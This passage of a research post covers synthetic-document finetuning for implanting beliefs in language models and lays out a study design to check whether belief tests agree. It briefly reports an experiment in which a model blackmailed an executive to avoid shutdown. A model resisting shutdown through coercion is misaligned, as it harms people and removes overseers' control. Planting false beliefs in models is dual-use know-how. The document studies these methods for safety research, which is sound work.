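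Plausibility could also explain the negative correlation. Implausible facts may both raise the falsity reading and make the model give in. If so, correlations of about 0.61 between plausibility and each measure, in opposite directions, would be enough to produce the −0.37. Slocum and colleagues found a stronger link with plausibility for most of their measures. Comparing facts of similar plausibility among the 80 would be a simple check.

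### When documents change opinions but not actions

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, presented at ICML in 2026, found less generalization from SDF than Slocum and colleagues did. Finetuning models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses changed the sentiment of their answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior on downstream tasks. In a second experiment, finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations did affect behavior on a downstream task that measured gender bias.

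The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Code for a smart oven has to contain a temperature, so a model that believes 450°F is correct can apply that belief directly. A model that has learned more about factory farming may not act differently unless it also cares more about animals. Slocum and colleagues say that they studied isolated facts, and that many uses would need connected systems of beliefs or beliefs about values.

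Before treating unchanged behavior as evidence against a belief, a researcher should check that the belief would change the behavior. Sutradhar and Roger tested a model in a scenario where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. They put a statement that the situation was real in the slot. The model blackmailed the executive in 8 of 120 runs with the statement and 13 of 120 without it, which isn't a clear difference. But without the statement, the model said the situation was a test in only 5 of 120 runs, so there was little suspicion for the statement to remove. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether the model believed the statement.

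### How to test whether the criteria agree

An agreement study can show whether the tests measure the same thing, but it can't score them against a known right answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that the methods for checking whether SDF has worked are essentially the same as those for checking any other belief in a model. If a probe and a behavioral test disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which is wrong.

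The best way to find out whether two tests measure the same property is to change the training in ways that should affect belief and traces of training differently. If they do, each change should move both results in the same direction. The table gives the expected effects of four such changes, based partly on earlier results.

| Change to the training | Belief in the fact | Traces of training |
|---|---|---|
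| More documents | Stronger | Stronger |
| More ordinary web text | Little change, at least in larger models | Weaker |
| Documents that openly call an egregious fact false | Weaker | Little change |
| An instruction to pretend, removed before testing | Much weaker | Probably still present |

Varying only the number of documents would make almost any two tests appear to agree, because belief and traces both grow with the number of documents. The other three changes can separate belief from traces. If the adversarial probe still detected facts that the model had only pretended to believe, but detected fewer facts after training with more web text, it would seem to be measuring traces.

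The study also has to separate belief from plausibility. A researcher could sort about 100 facts into five bands of plausibility, then randomly assign facts in each band to 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Two studies of ordinary beliefs use a similar control by comparing beliefs that a model holds with similar confidence. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates from a model's representations how well its other beliefs support a given one. It then compares beliefs to which the model assigns equal probability, to test whether this estimate predicts which ones survive pressure. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) uses only questions that a model answers correctly every time, and tests whether consistent answers to related questions predict which of these beliefs are robust. The same comparisons with implanted facts would show whether a criterion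 predicts robustness beyond what the model's confidence already predicts.

All the tests should start from the same model, but they need different numbers of implanted facts. The adversarial probe has to be trained on many facts in one model, while the test for activation shifts needs a model with only one, since the shifts from several facts would mix. A researcher could implant each fact twice, once alone and once in a shared model, and run the standard probe and the behavioral tests on both copies. If a fact's scores differed between the copies, its results on the adversarial probe and the activation-shift test wouldn't be comparable.

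Unreliable tests can also hide agreement. The researcher should score each fact twice with each test, using different questions each time or, for a probe, different training statements. The correlation between the two sets of scores is the test's reliability. If one test has a reliability of 0.7 and another 0.8, their observed correlation can't be expected to exceed √(0.7 × 0.8), or about 0.75, even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then suggest an underlying correlation of about 0.8. The tests should also use different question formats, because two tests based on the same multiple-choice questions may correlate because of the shared questions rather than the belief being tested.

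For pass-or-fail results, the percentage of matching verdicts is misleading. If two unrelated tests each pass 80% of facts, they agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the tests agreed on 80% of facts, κ would be 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

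Researchers should run the same tests on naturally learned facts matched to the implanted ones. If the criteria disagree just as often about the natural facts, their disagreement about implanted facts is not evidence that the model represents implanted facts unusually.

The documents would be fairly cheap. Slocum and colleagues report that generating 40,000 documents for one fact costs about $80 with Claude 3.5 Haiku, or $16 with GPT-4.1 Nano. Documents for 100 facts would therefore cost at most $8,000 or $1,600, plus the cost of training the models.
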